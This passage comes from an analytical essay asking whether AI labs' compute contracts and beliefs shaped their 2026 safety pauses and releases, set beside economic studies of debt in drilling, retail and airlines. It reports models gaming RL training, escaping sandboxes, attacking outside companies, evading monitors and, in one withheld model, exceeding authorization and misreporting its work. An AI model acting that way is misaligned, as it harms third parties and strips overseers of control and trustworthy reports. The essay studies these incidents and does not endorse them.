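Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably suspended the higher-risk RL environments by then, but it didn't announce this until August 31. A LessWrong commentator wrote in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that the suspension looked smaller than OpenAI's two-week halt.

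The contract explanation might predict this difference if Anthropic owed more relative to its income, but whether it did depends on which commitments we count. OpenAI's $730 billion of signed contracts was about 20 times its expected 2026 revenue. Anthropic's ratio was about 9 for minimum purchases alone and 26 with leases and maximum amounts. OpenAI's incident was also more serious, since its models broke out of a closed system while Anthropic's models had an open connection. The difference in severity alone could explain why OpenAI's pause was longer.

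### Anthropic's stops before the incidents

The summer pauses are hard to interpret because they happened under public attention, and a lab that had just hacked another company could hardly continue as normal. Anthropic's decisions earlier in 2026 are useful evidence because it made them before any public outcry, though we have only its own account of them.

In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn high scores in training without doing the tasks properly. It threw away three days of RL training and restarted from an earlier version. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped developing most new features.

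Anthropic signed its take-or-pay contract with Amazon in the same month, so the new contract didn't prevent it from interrupting its work. But the freeze applied to changes in the environments, so training on the existing ones could continue, and moving engineers doesn't leave machines idle. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, which suggests the missing features cost Anthropic little.

The freeze happened because Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, and it suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents it reported in July. This meets the earlier definition of aggressive conduct, because the checks had fallen behind development.

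Anthropic doesn't blame its compute contracts for this problem, which had built up by the spring, before most of the capacity in its largest deals arrived. Still, a lab with more machines for RL needs more environments to run on them, so large compute purchases could strain safety checks even if nobody worried about the bill. In that case, easier payment terms would help less than hiring more reviewers or limiting how quickly the lab adds environments.

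### What happened to the idle compute

OpenAI hasn't said how many of its machines the pauses left idle. The August post attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security requirements but gives no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who put the compute cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million, but that estimate doesn't cover the pause.

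OpenAI had other uses for some of the machines. It continued smaller runs and kept serving customers. In September it also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, to find weak points. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "high-compute red-teaming". RL training involves a lot of inference (running a model to produce answers), so some of the machines may also have been suitable for handling customers' requests.

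We don't know whether the largest RL run left any machines idle. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August, but wrote on September 1 that it had "restarted" the run. If the run was still only planned in July, OpenAI may have been able to use the machines for other projects until it began.

We can put a rough upper bound on the waste. OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026 and a cash burn of $45 billion, so it planned to spend about $81 billion. Suppose that all of this went on compute, that each general pause idled 66% of it (the share Anthropic uses for training, research and other internal work), and that OpenAI recovered nothing. Then

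two-week pause: $81 billion × 14/365 × 0.66 ≈ $2.1 billion

11-day pause: $81 billion × 11/365 × 0.66 ≈ $1.6 billion

The total is $3.7 billion, less than 3% of the $130 billion OpenAI had on its balance sheet at the end of September. The longer hold on the largest run could raise that total, but the true cost was probably far lower, because OpenAI also pays for staff and much else and used some of the machines for other work. Oracle's $300 billion contract also hadn't taken effect.

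The safeguards OpenAI introduced after the pauses may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it monitors. If that inference makes up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring uses about 5% of its compute budget, or $4 billion a year. A take-or-pay contract could help safety in this case, because extra monitoring costs a lab almost nothing when it runs on spare machines the lab must pay for anyway. During a shortage, however, monitoring takes machines away from training or customers.

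### How investors and suppliers responded

Investors were still willing to fund OpenAI after the pauses. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had hoped for a higher valuation, but its flat revenue is enough to explain the difference. TensorWave also signed its contract with OpenAI that month, so the pauses did not deter at least one supplier.

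Investors may not have wanted OpenAI to keep going either, since a second hack would have made the lab less attractive to buyers as it prepared to sell shares. Dependence on outside money may therefore have favored caution for a few weeks. The contract explanation assumes that investors reward speed, which is more plausible when nothing has recently gone wrong.

### When the labs started again

Even a pause that costs a lab little can end too early. If compute commitments cause aggressive conduct, we would expect the lab to restart as soon as it could defend the decision, perhaps before it had fixed everything.

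OpenAI had some evidence of progress by the end of August. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results come from OpenAI itself, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

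In the September pause, OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated machines and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and when it resumed training on October 1, it no longer gave the models access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages for the models to practice on. The restriction is lasting, and a lab that only wanted to get its machines running again could have stopped at fixing the flaws.

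Outsiders hadn't confirmed all of the repairs, however. On October 22, three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A more cautious lab might have waited for them to check. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until October 23, when it had already been training again for twice as long as it had paused.

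AISI, which has no customers or investors, also stopped its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. On October 1, about eight weeks after reporting the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations that week. Anthropic's outside tests were running again within about a month. The difference fits the idea that commercial pressure shortens pauses, but this is only one comparison, and the gap may have other causes. In AISI's incident, AI agents had acted against real people, and a small public body may need longer to rebuild its systems.

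### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a different pressure, the need for revenue and investment, drove the company's releases. Withholding a model at that stage loses the sales and publicity of a launch, but it needn't idle any training machines, since the lab can move on to the next model.

*OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the concerns arose from the company's internal tests. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users.

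OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The only longer gap since the spring was the 77 days before GPT-5.6, so the missing release is barely noticeable in the overall schedule. But an October launch would have given OpenAI something new to sell in a quarter when its revenue stopped growing. By the end of November, OpenAI was about $1 billion a month below its internal outlook. If the missing model had caused the whole shortfall, withholding it would have been costing OpenAI about $1 billion a month by then. The real effect was probably smaller, since the poor reception of GPT-6.2 may explain part of the shortfall.

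OpenAI accepted this cost while it was raising money, which is fairly strong evidence that financial pressure doesn't always determine what a lab does. But safety may not have been its only reason. Businesses don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so a lab could withhold such a model just to protect its sales.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety document for the model's successor, GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for the ability to improve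 AI systems.

So OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of two faults, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse on one of them than the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, and OpenAI strengthened its monitoring before the launch. OpenAI may also have become less willing to miss a second launch after two months of flat revenue. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1's results on the same tests, we could tell which explanation is more likely. If the two models scored about the same, it would be commercial pressure.

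### Changing the danger while the contracts stay the same

The pauses resemble a natural experiment in which the leaders' view of the danger changed. The labs owed roughly the same amounts in August as in July, but in between they learned that their models could escape from tests and attack real companies. Their conduct then changed, so beliefs about danger affect conduct even when contracts stay the same.

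The labs' statements support this reading. OpenAI wrote that the incident, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its own research had made better safeguards more urgent. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not shown that its models were misaligned to this degree. Expecting powerful AI soon gives leaders a reason to hurry, but it can also make them stop when they see that they can't control what they have built, so the belief explanation has to include both effects.

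The effect of the contracts has not been measured. Measuring it would require knowing how long OpenAI would have paused if it had owed nothing. If it would have paused for four weeks instead of two, the contracts halved the pause, but the public record would not show this.

The pauses rule out the most extreme claim, that a lab with enormous compute obligations can't afford to stop. They are weaker evidence against a moderate effect of those obligations on conduct, because under the formula for the extra cost of delay, contracts should matter little when a lab stops for a few weeks and keeps its customers. A stop of six months, or one that took released models away from customers, would be a stronger test.

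OpenAI restarted smaller work first and held its largest run until August 28. If it had mainly wanted to fill its machines, it would probably have started with the largest run. The order suggests that OpenAI was concerned about danger, since the largest run was likely to produce the most capable model. This evidence isn't decisive, because the smaller runs may have kept the same machines busy.

### Amodei's call and the release of Opus 5.5

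On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first proposal. Altman agreed with the essay's call and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release deserves as much weight as the pauses because it shows that Anthropic didn't regard its own warning about the speed of AI development as a reason to wait. It isn't aggressive conduct by itself, since it doesn't show that Anthropic shortened any tests.

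Anthropic had explained on August 31 that pacing within one company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the industry means preventing a race in which everyone lowers their standards. It wrote that industry-wide pacing requires an arrangement between companies and governments that others can verify. By this reasoning, Anthropic could release Opus 5.5 once it had judged the model safe and still want the whole field to slow down. Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that pacing has to be industry-wide.

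The distinction is coherent but also convenient for Anthropic. The company decides for itself when safety and speed conflict, and its condition for slowing down further depends on what other companies and governments do. It can therefore support a slowdown for years without ever delaying a model for that reason.

There was little sign of one in the autumn. OpenAI wrote in October that it favored both joint action by the labs and government measures to change their incentives, and promised detailed proposals "soon". Between November 9 and 17, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a new flagship model. OpenAI released its model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and advertised that the model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

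### Why Anthropic wants to slow down only with others

Contracts, rivalry and belief could each lead a lab to insist that everyone slow down together.

If Anthropic were mainly worried about paying for idle machines, it should prefer to stop alone. In the earlier estimates, a two-month halt added $0.8 billion to $2.3 billion to Anthropic's costs if it stopped alone, and $4.6 billion if every lab halted training. The condition Anthropic sets would therefore make its idle compute more expensive.

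The need for revenue is a better financial reason to fear pausing alone. A lab that stops alone can lose customers to its competitors, and Anthropic has told investors that it must grow quickly to meet its commitments. In a joint slowdown it would keep its customers but grow more slowly, and it would still owe the same amount. So the contracts could make Anthropic fear a solo pause more. But a lab without them would also fear losing customers, and Google and Meta weakened their pause pledges too.

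Rivalry explains the condition more simply. A lab would fall behind if it stopped alone, but not if the others stopped too. A leading lab might even welcome a joint slowdown because it would protect its lead. That motive is less convincing for Anthropic, which would have given up a chance to pull ahead. Its annualized revenue and OpenAI's, counted the same way, were both around $70 billion that autumn, and Anthropic's was growing much faster. A joint slowdown would still have protected both companies from the labs behind them.

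Belief is harder to separate from rivalry. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, arguing that careless labs would otherwise set the pace. Leaders who sincerely believe this would insist on the same condition as leaders who only want to win. One test would be to offer Anthropic a verified agreement that left it slightly behind a competitor with equally good safeguards, which it should accept if its stated reason is the real one.

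Rivalry probably explains most of the condition, together with the belief that it would be dangerous to let less careful labs lead. Anthropic's contracts offer some support for this view. The company enlarged its commitments to Microsoft and SpaceX in the autumn, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, but the published exit terms of its main contracts don't include a right to suspend payments during a safety pause. Its suppliers may have refused to grant one. If they didn't, Anthropic either doesn't think the bill would stop it from pausing or doesn't expect to pause for long.

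## What oil drilling, airlines and retail show about fixed obligations

Economists have measured the effects of financial obligations more directly in some other industries than anyone has at AI labs. These industries record thousands of similar decisions, such as when to start pumping oil from a well or how much stock to keep on a shelf. Some of the studies cover effects on speed, and others cover effects on quality or safety.

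### Oil companies that hurried before a loan review

In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2017) studied American shale companies that had a clear reason to wait before completing their wells. These companies pay a contractor about $3.5 million to drill a well, and later pay a similar amount to "complete" it by fracturing the rock, after which the oil flows immediately. They can leave a drilled well idle for months before completing it. Because a completed well produces most in its first month, the oil price at that time largely determines what it earns.

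The price of oil collapsed in late 2014 after OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, decided not to support it. By February 2015, oil for delivery in six months cost 11% more than oil for immediate delivery. A company could agree to sell at the higher future price and leave its oil in the ground until then. Gilje and his co-authors estimate that waiting one month would have added 5% to the value of a typical well.

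They compared wells drilled in the autumn of 2014 with wells drilled a year earlier, when waiting brought no such reward. In 2014, most companies waited about a month longer to complete their wells, but the most indebted fifth didn't. Failing to wait cost those companies about $124,000 per well, which added up to roughly 1.2% of the value of their shares. The difference held among wells within the same six-mile-wide square of land, where the rock is similar, so the indebted companies weren't simply working on different kinds of wells.

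The second test comes closer to a natural experiment. Many of the companies had credit lines secured on their oil reserves, which their banks reviewed about every six months. The contracts had set the spring 2015 review dates well before the oil price fell. In the month before a review, the indebted companies completed 22% of the wells they had drilled that autumn, compared with 9% in the month after. For the other companies, the share fell from 12% to 7%. Poor management could explain why a company always hurries, but not why it would hurry in March, before a review, and slow down in April.

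The indebted companies seem to have hurried because banks lend more against a producing well than against one that is only drilled. Before a review they completed wells that produced 417 barrels a day, compared with 292 for wells completed afterwards. They also favored land with no producing well, where a first success raises the bank's valuation of the surrounding reserves. Gilje and colleagues estimate that completing a well a month early increased its value as collateral by 7 to 14%. Fear of running out of cash doesn't explain the rush, because completing a well uses cash that takes about 20 months to earn back. The companies also earned about three times their interest payments and had drawn only 37% of their credit lines.

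Rigsby (2020) found that companies with this kind of credit line got about 9% more oil from each well than companies without one, mostly in the first two years. That fits the idea that borrowers choose wells to please their banks, though companies with better land may also find it easier to get such loans.

The main weakness of *Drilling and Debt* is that companies choose how much to borrow, and the indebted ones were also smaller. Using the review dates addresses much of this problem, but only for the change in pace around a review. The study also measures when companies completed their wells but not how carefully they did the work.

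### Leases that expire

Drillers also hurry when they have no debt. A company that leases the right to drill in the US usually has to start a producing well within a few years or lose the lease. One well keeps the lease for as long as it produces, and the company can add more later.

*Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) examined 1,226 areas of about a square mile each in Louisiana's Haynesville gas field. Drilling rose sharply just before the first lease in an area expired. Many leases let the company pay for a two-year extension, and where the first lease to expire had this option, the first rush was smaller and a larger one came two years later. Of the areas with any drilling, 74% had only one well, which suggests that many companies drilled to keep their leases.

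Some of these wells were bad investments. In a smaller sample of 73 wells, those drilled with no lease about to expire earned an estimated $1.18 million on average. Those drilled when leases on more than a tenth of the land were about to expire earned an estimated $0.24 million on average, and 37% of them lost money.

The rise in drilling before a deadline can't show when companies would have drilled without one. They might have drilled the same wells a year later or never, and a company that plans ahead may speed up long before the last month. Herrnstadt and colleagues therefore built a model of the companies' decisions. When the landowner receives a typical royalty of 25% of revenue, the modeled chance of drilling within five years is 22% without a deadline and 42% with one. These estimates depend on assumptions about prices, costs and what companies know about the rock.

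Two of their results suggest that haste is not always harmful. The wells drilled just before a deadline were complete, and their output, water use and reported costs were not unusually low, so companies seem to have drilled earlier without being less thorough. In the model, the deadlines also slightly increased the combined gains of companies and landowners, because the royalty otherwise makes companies wait too long to drill.

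### Empty shelves, lost bags and injuries

The evidence on quality is less favorable to indebted firms. In *Running on Empty?*, Matsa (2011) used data from the government surveyors who collect prices in American shops every month for the consumer price index and record when a product is missing. He matched these records of missing products to supermarkets' accounts and a list of companies that had borrowed heavily, and concluded that heavily indebted supermarkets let products run out to save cash for debt payments.

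Stores ran out of items 8 to 9% more often after such borrowing, according to *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011), an article on the research in Kellogg Insight, which Matsa's business school publishes. The increase is relative, so a store that normally lacks 50 of every 1,000 products would lack 54 or 55. Even small gaps can reduce profits, because annoyed customers shop elsewhere. Safeway cut its inventory by $75 million within two years of borrowing heavily in 1986. The cut saved $19 million a year, but Matsa estimates it reduced long-run profits by about $68 million.

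Supermarkets don't borrow at random either. Large loans often pay for a buyout, and the new owners might cut inventory even without the debt.

Airlines' service quality changed with the pressure to pay creditors. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios found that quality fell when airlines were in financial distress but was better in formal bankruptcy than in distress. They measured quality by lost or delayed baggage and punctuality, and tried to correct for the possibility that bad service causes financial trouble.

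This difference matters because an airline in bankruptcy is hardly in better financial health. American law lets a bankrupt company keep operating while it suspends most payments on old debts, so managers no longer have to find cash for them each month. They also have to persuade passengers that the airline has a future. The improvement suggests that struggling to keep up payments damages quality more than the debt itself does. But bankrupt airlines often cut flights, which may explain some of the improvement, because a smaller schedule is easier to run on time.

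Two other studies deal with physical safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked American workplaces' injury records to their owners' finances. Injury rates rose with debt. They also rose after owners lost cash and fell after owners gained it. The changes in cash are better evidence than the link with debt, because careless managers might both borrow too much and neglect safety, but a windfall doesn't change their character. However, a windfall can change how busy a factory is, which affects how many accidents happen there.

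Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more serious. Companies recall products only for faults that somebody has discovered, so a company that stops looking for faults could seem safer for a while. An AI lab could seem safer in the same way if it ran fewer tests and so reported fewer dangerous results.

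Debt doesn't seem to lower quality at every firm. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that those with more debt sold lower-quality goods, but only if they lacked the internal funds to cover current expenses. This matters for labs that owe a lot but also hold a lot of cash.

### What managers expect

Economists have also tested whether managers' beliefs affect how much their companies invest. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) used a quarterly Duke University survey in which chief financial officers forecast earnings growth. Companies whose CFOs expected faster growth planned to invest more, and later did so. The forecasts contained information that was missing from standard measures such as the company's market value.

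A finance chief may expect growth because the company really has better opportunities, in which case the opportunities cause both the forecast and the investment. But Gennaioli and his co-authors found that finance chiefs predictably expected too much after a period of high earnings. That excess optimism doesn't reflect real opportunities, so researchers could in principle use it to isolate the effect of belief on investment.

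A company that invests more after a good year may be too optimistic, or it may simply have more money. The same two explanations are possible for Anthropic, whose purchase commitments and revenue rose together in early 2026.

Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, measured overconfidence by what chief executives of large American companies did with their own stock options, rather than by what they said. These options give the holder the right to buy company shares at a set price. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so it is usually wise to cash in valuable options early. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept holding them as overconfident. Good inside information does not seem to explain the choice, because on average these executives would have earned at least as much by selling and investing in the stock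 market as a whole.

Investment depended more on cash flow at companies with overconfident chief executives, especially companies that would otherwise have had to sell shares. Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives overestimate the returns on their projects and think investors undervalue the company, so they spend freely when the company has its own cash but hold back when they would have to sell shares at a price they consider too low.

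So belief and finance act together in this study, with the same extra $1 billion leading to more investment under one chief executive than under another. But executives aren't assigned to companies at random, so boards may have chosen bold executives for companies that were already about to expand.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit this description well, because both have repeatedly sold shares to pay for expansion. Their leaders may think the price is fair, or that falling behind would be worse than selling shares for too little. Now that Anthropic is listed, its executives have to disclose their trades in its shares. Once they are free to sell, researchers could see how much of their own wealth the executives keep in the company. That would be better evidence of what they believe than interviews given while raising money, although founders also keep shares out of loyalty or to reassure investors.

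Neither study measures whether companies rush or skip checks. Both support the claim that leaders' beliefs influence how much compute a lab buys, which few people dispute, but they don't show whether the same beliefs make the lab cut its safety tests.

### Which findings apply to AI labs

Like debt, a take-or-pay contract is a fixed obligation, but it gives the lab computing capacity that brings in revenue while demand lasts. Unlike a bank, which can cut a credit line after a bad review, a supplier usually can't shrink the contract. For each study, it is important to know whether the result depends on a firm being short of cash.

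| Study | Source of pressure | Effect | Does the firm have to be short of cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilje and colleagues | Loan reviews on fixed dates | Earlier completion of wells | No, but it must depend on lenders |
| Herrnstadt and colleagues | Leases about to expire | Drilling just before the deadline | No |
| Matsa | Heavy borrowing | Emptier shelves | Probably, since stores were saving cash for debt payments |
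| Bernini and colleagues | Debt relative to assets | Lower-quality exports | Yes |
| Phillips and Sertsios | Financial distress | Worse baggage handling and punctuality | Yes, and service was better in bankruptcy |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt and changes in cash | More injuries | Partly, because injuries also rose with debt |
| Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam | Debt | More frequent and more serious recalls | Unclear |

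The results on quality apply least to the labs of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold large cash reserves and can still sell shares, so they are more like the French exporters that could pay their own expenses, where debt had no visible effect on quality. This could change around 2028 if revenue falls short of expectations. The distressed airlines would then be a better guide, and the most dangerous period might be the months when a lab was struggling to pay, before it renegotiated or went bankrupt.

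Even then, a lab might not cut its safety tests in the way a supermarket cuts inventory. Keeping shelves full uses a lot of cash, while a week of testing uses relatively little but delays sales. A lab that needs to save money is therefore more likely to cut its safety staff or their compute, and one that needs revenue is more likely to shorten the tests. Customers also notice an empty shelf immediately but can't see that a lab skipped a test, so the lab has less reason to fear losing them over it.

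*Drilling and Debt* applies better, because the indebted drillers weren't close to default. They depended on lenders who would soon decide how much to lend them, much as labs depend on investors. This suggests looking for haste just before a lab raises money, rather than throughout the life of its contracts.

Anthropic's record offers a hint of this. It released Opus 4.6 a week before it raised $30 billion in February 2026, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading in November. Anthropic releases a flagship about every 88 days, so a randomly chosen date has an 11% chance of falling within ten days after a release. But another funding announcement, in May, didn't closely follow any flagship in the earlier count. Unlike a driller with a fixed review date, Anthropic also influences when it releases models and when it raises money, and a lab that has just launched a good model can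 ask for a higher price. Google and OpenAI also released models in the same November week, without selling shares to the public.

The lease study applies most widely because a deadline can hurry a rich company as easily as a poor one. For AI labs, the closest equivalent to a lease is funding that depends on meeting a condition, rather than the monthly compute bill. Part of Amazon's funding for OpenAI and part of Google's for Anthropic work this way. If the condition has a deadline, a lab could have a strong reason to launch before it. The Louisiana extensions suggest that a later deadline would postpone much of the rush. These terms therefore deserve more attention than the announced totals.

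A take-or-pay contract with a true-up also creates a deadline, though a weaker one. Suppose a lab must pay for $12 billion of compute a year and has used $10 billion by the end of November. It can use another $2 billion in December at no extra cost. We would expect the lab to do a burst of training or offer customers discounts, just as drilling clusters before a lease expires. The lab could do this without shortening any tests, just as the drillers still built proper wells.

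### A natural experiment for labs

A good test for AI labs would, like the fixed loan reviews, use an event that changes what a lab owes, or when it has to pay, without changing its leaders' forecasts. Three kinds of event could do this, though each has a complication.

Late delivery is the most common case. Suppose a storm or a slow grid connection delays a data center by six months, and the lab doesn't have to pay until it opens. The lab owes less for half a year, so if its contracts were causing it to rush, safety tests should get longer. But it also has fewer machines, which would slow its releases and could leave less compute for the safety team. A later release could therefore have either cause. If testers got more time even though machines were scarce, that would be strong evidence that the lab had been rushing because of the payments. If they got less time, the result would be hard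 to interpret.

Payment dates are easier to plan for because leaders know them in advance. OpenAI's contract with Oracle takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic's monthly bill rises sharply late that year. Researchers should check whether tests get shorter in the months before these dates as well as after. If the labs have been adjusting gradually since they signed, there may be no sudden change to find, a limit Herrnstadt and his co-authors also faced. New machines also tend to arrive when the new bill does, so the most useful contracts are those that separate the two, such as Anthropic's rental from SpaceX, which began with two months at a reduced fee.

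A supplier's failure can suddenly remove a lab's obligation. The best test case would be a cloud company that goes bankrupt because of its own expensive loans, after which a new owner keeps the machines running for the lab on easier terms. The lab would then owe less but have the same capacity. If the supplier failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the case couldn't separate the effect of the commitment from the effect of beliefs, since the lab's leaders would have changed their forecasts too.

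In each case, researchers could compare the affected lab with others over the same period:

effect on testing = (days after − days before) at the affected lab − (days after − days before) at the other labs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's bill is postponed and the average time testers have with each of its models rises from 14 days to 20, while its competitors' average rises from 15 to 17. If the labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the postponement added four days. The true effect could be larger, because labs react to one another.

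The labs would have to record:

- the date on which testers received a version close to the final one, and whether the lab changed it afterwards
- the launch date that leaders had in mind when testing began, and every later change to it
- which planned tests the lab shortened or dropped, and who approved this
- the payments due each month, both as originally scheduled and as they turned out
- the lab's internal forecasts of demand and AI progress before and after the event, to check that they stayed the same

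The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could record the dates at the time, which would be more reliable than asking testers to remember them a year later.

The small number of models remains a problem. Suppose that testing time typically varies by 10 days from one model to the next, and that researchers have five models before the event and five after it at each of two labs. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could move the result, is then 10 × √(4/5), or about 9 days, so an effect would have to be around 18 days to be clearly distinguishable from chance. To detect an effect of five days, researchers would need about 64 models in each of the four groups, far more than any lab releases in a year. Combining several events would help. Timing each test instead of each model would also help, but by less than the number of tests suggests, because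 tests of the same model share a launch date. Researchers would have to start recording testing times before the larger bills arrive in 2027 to have a baseline for comparison.
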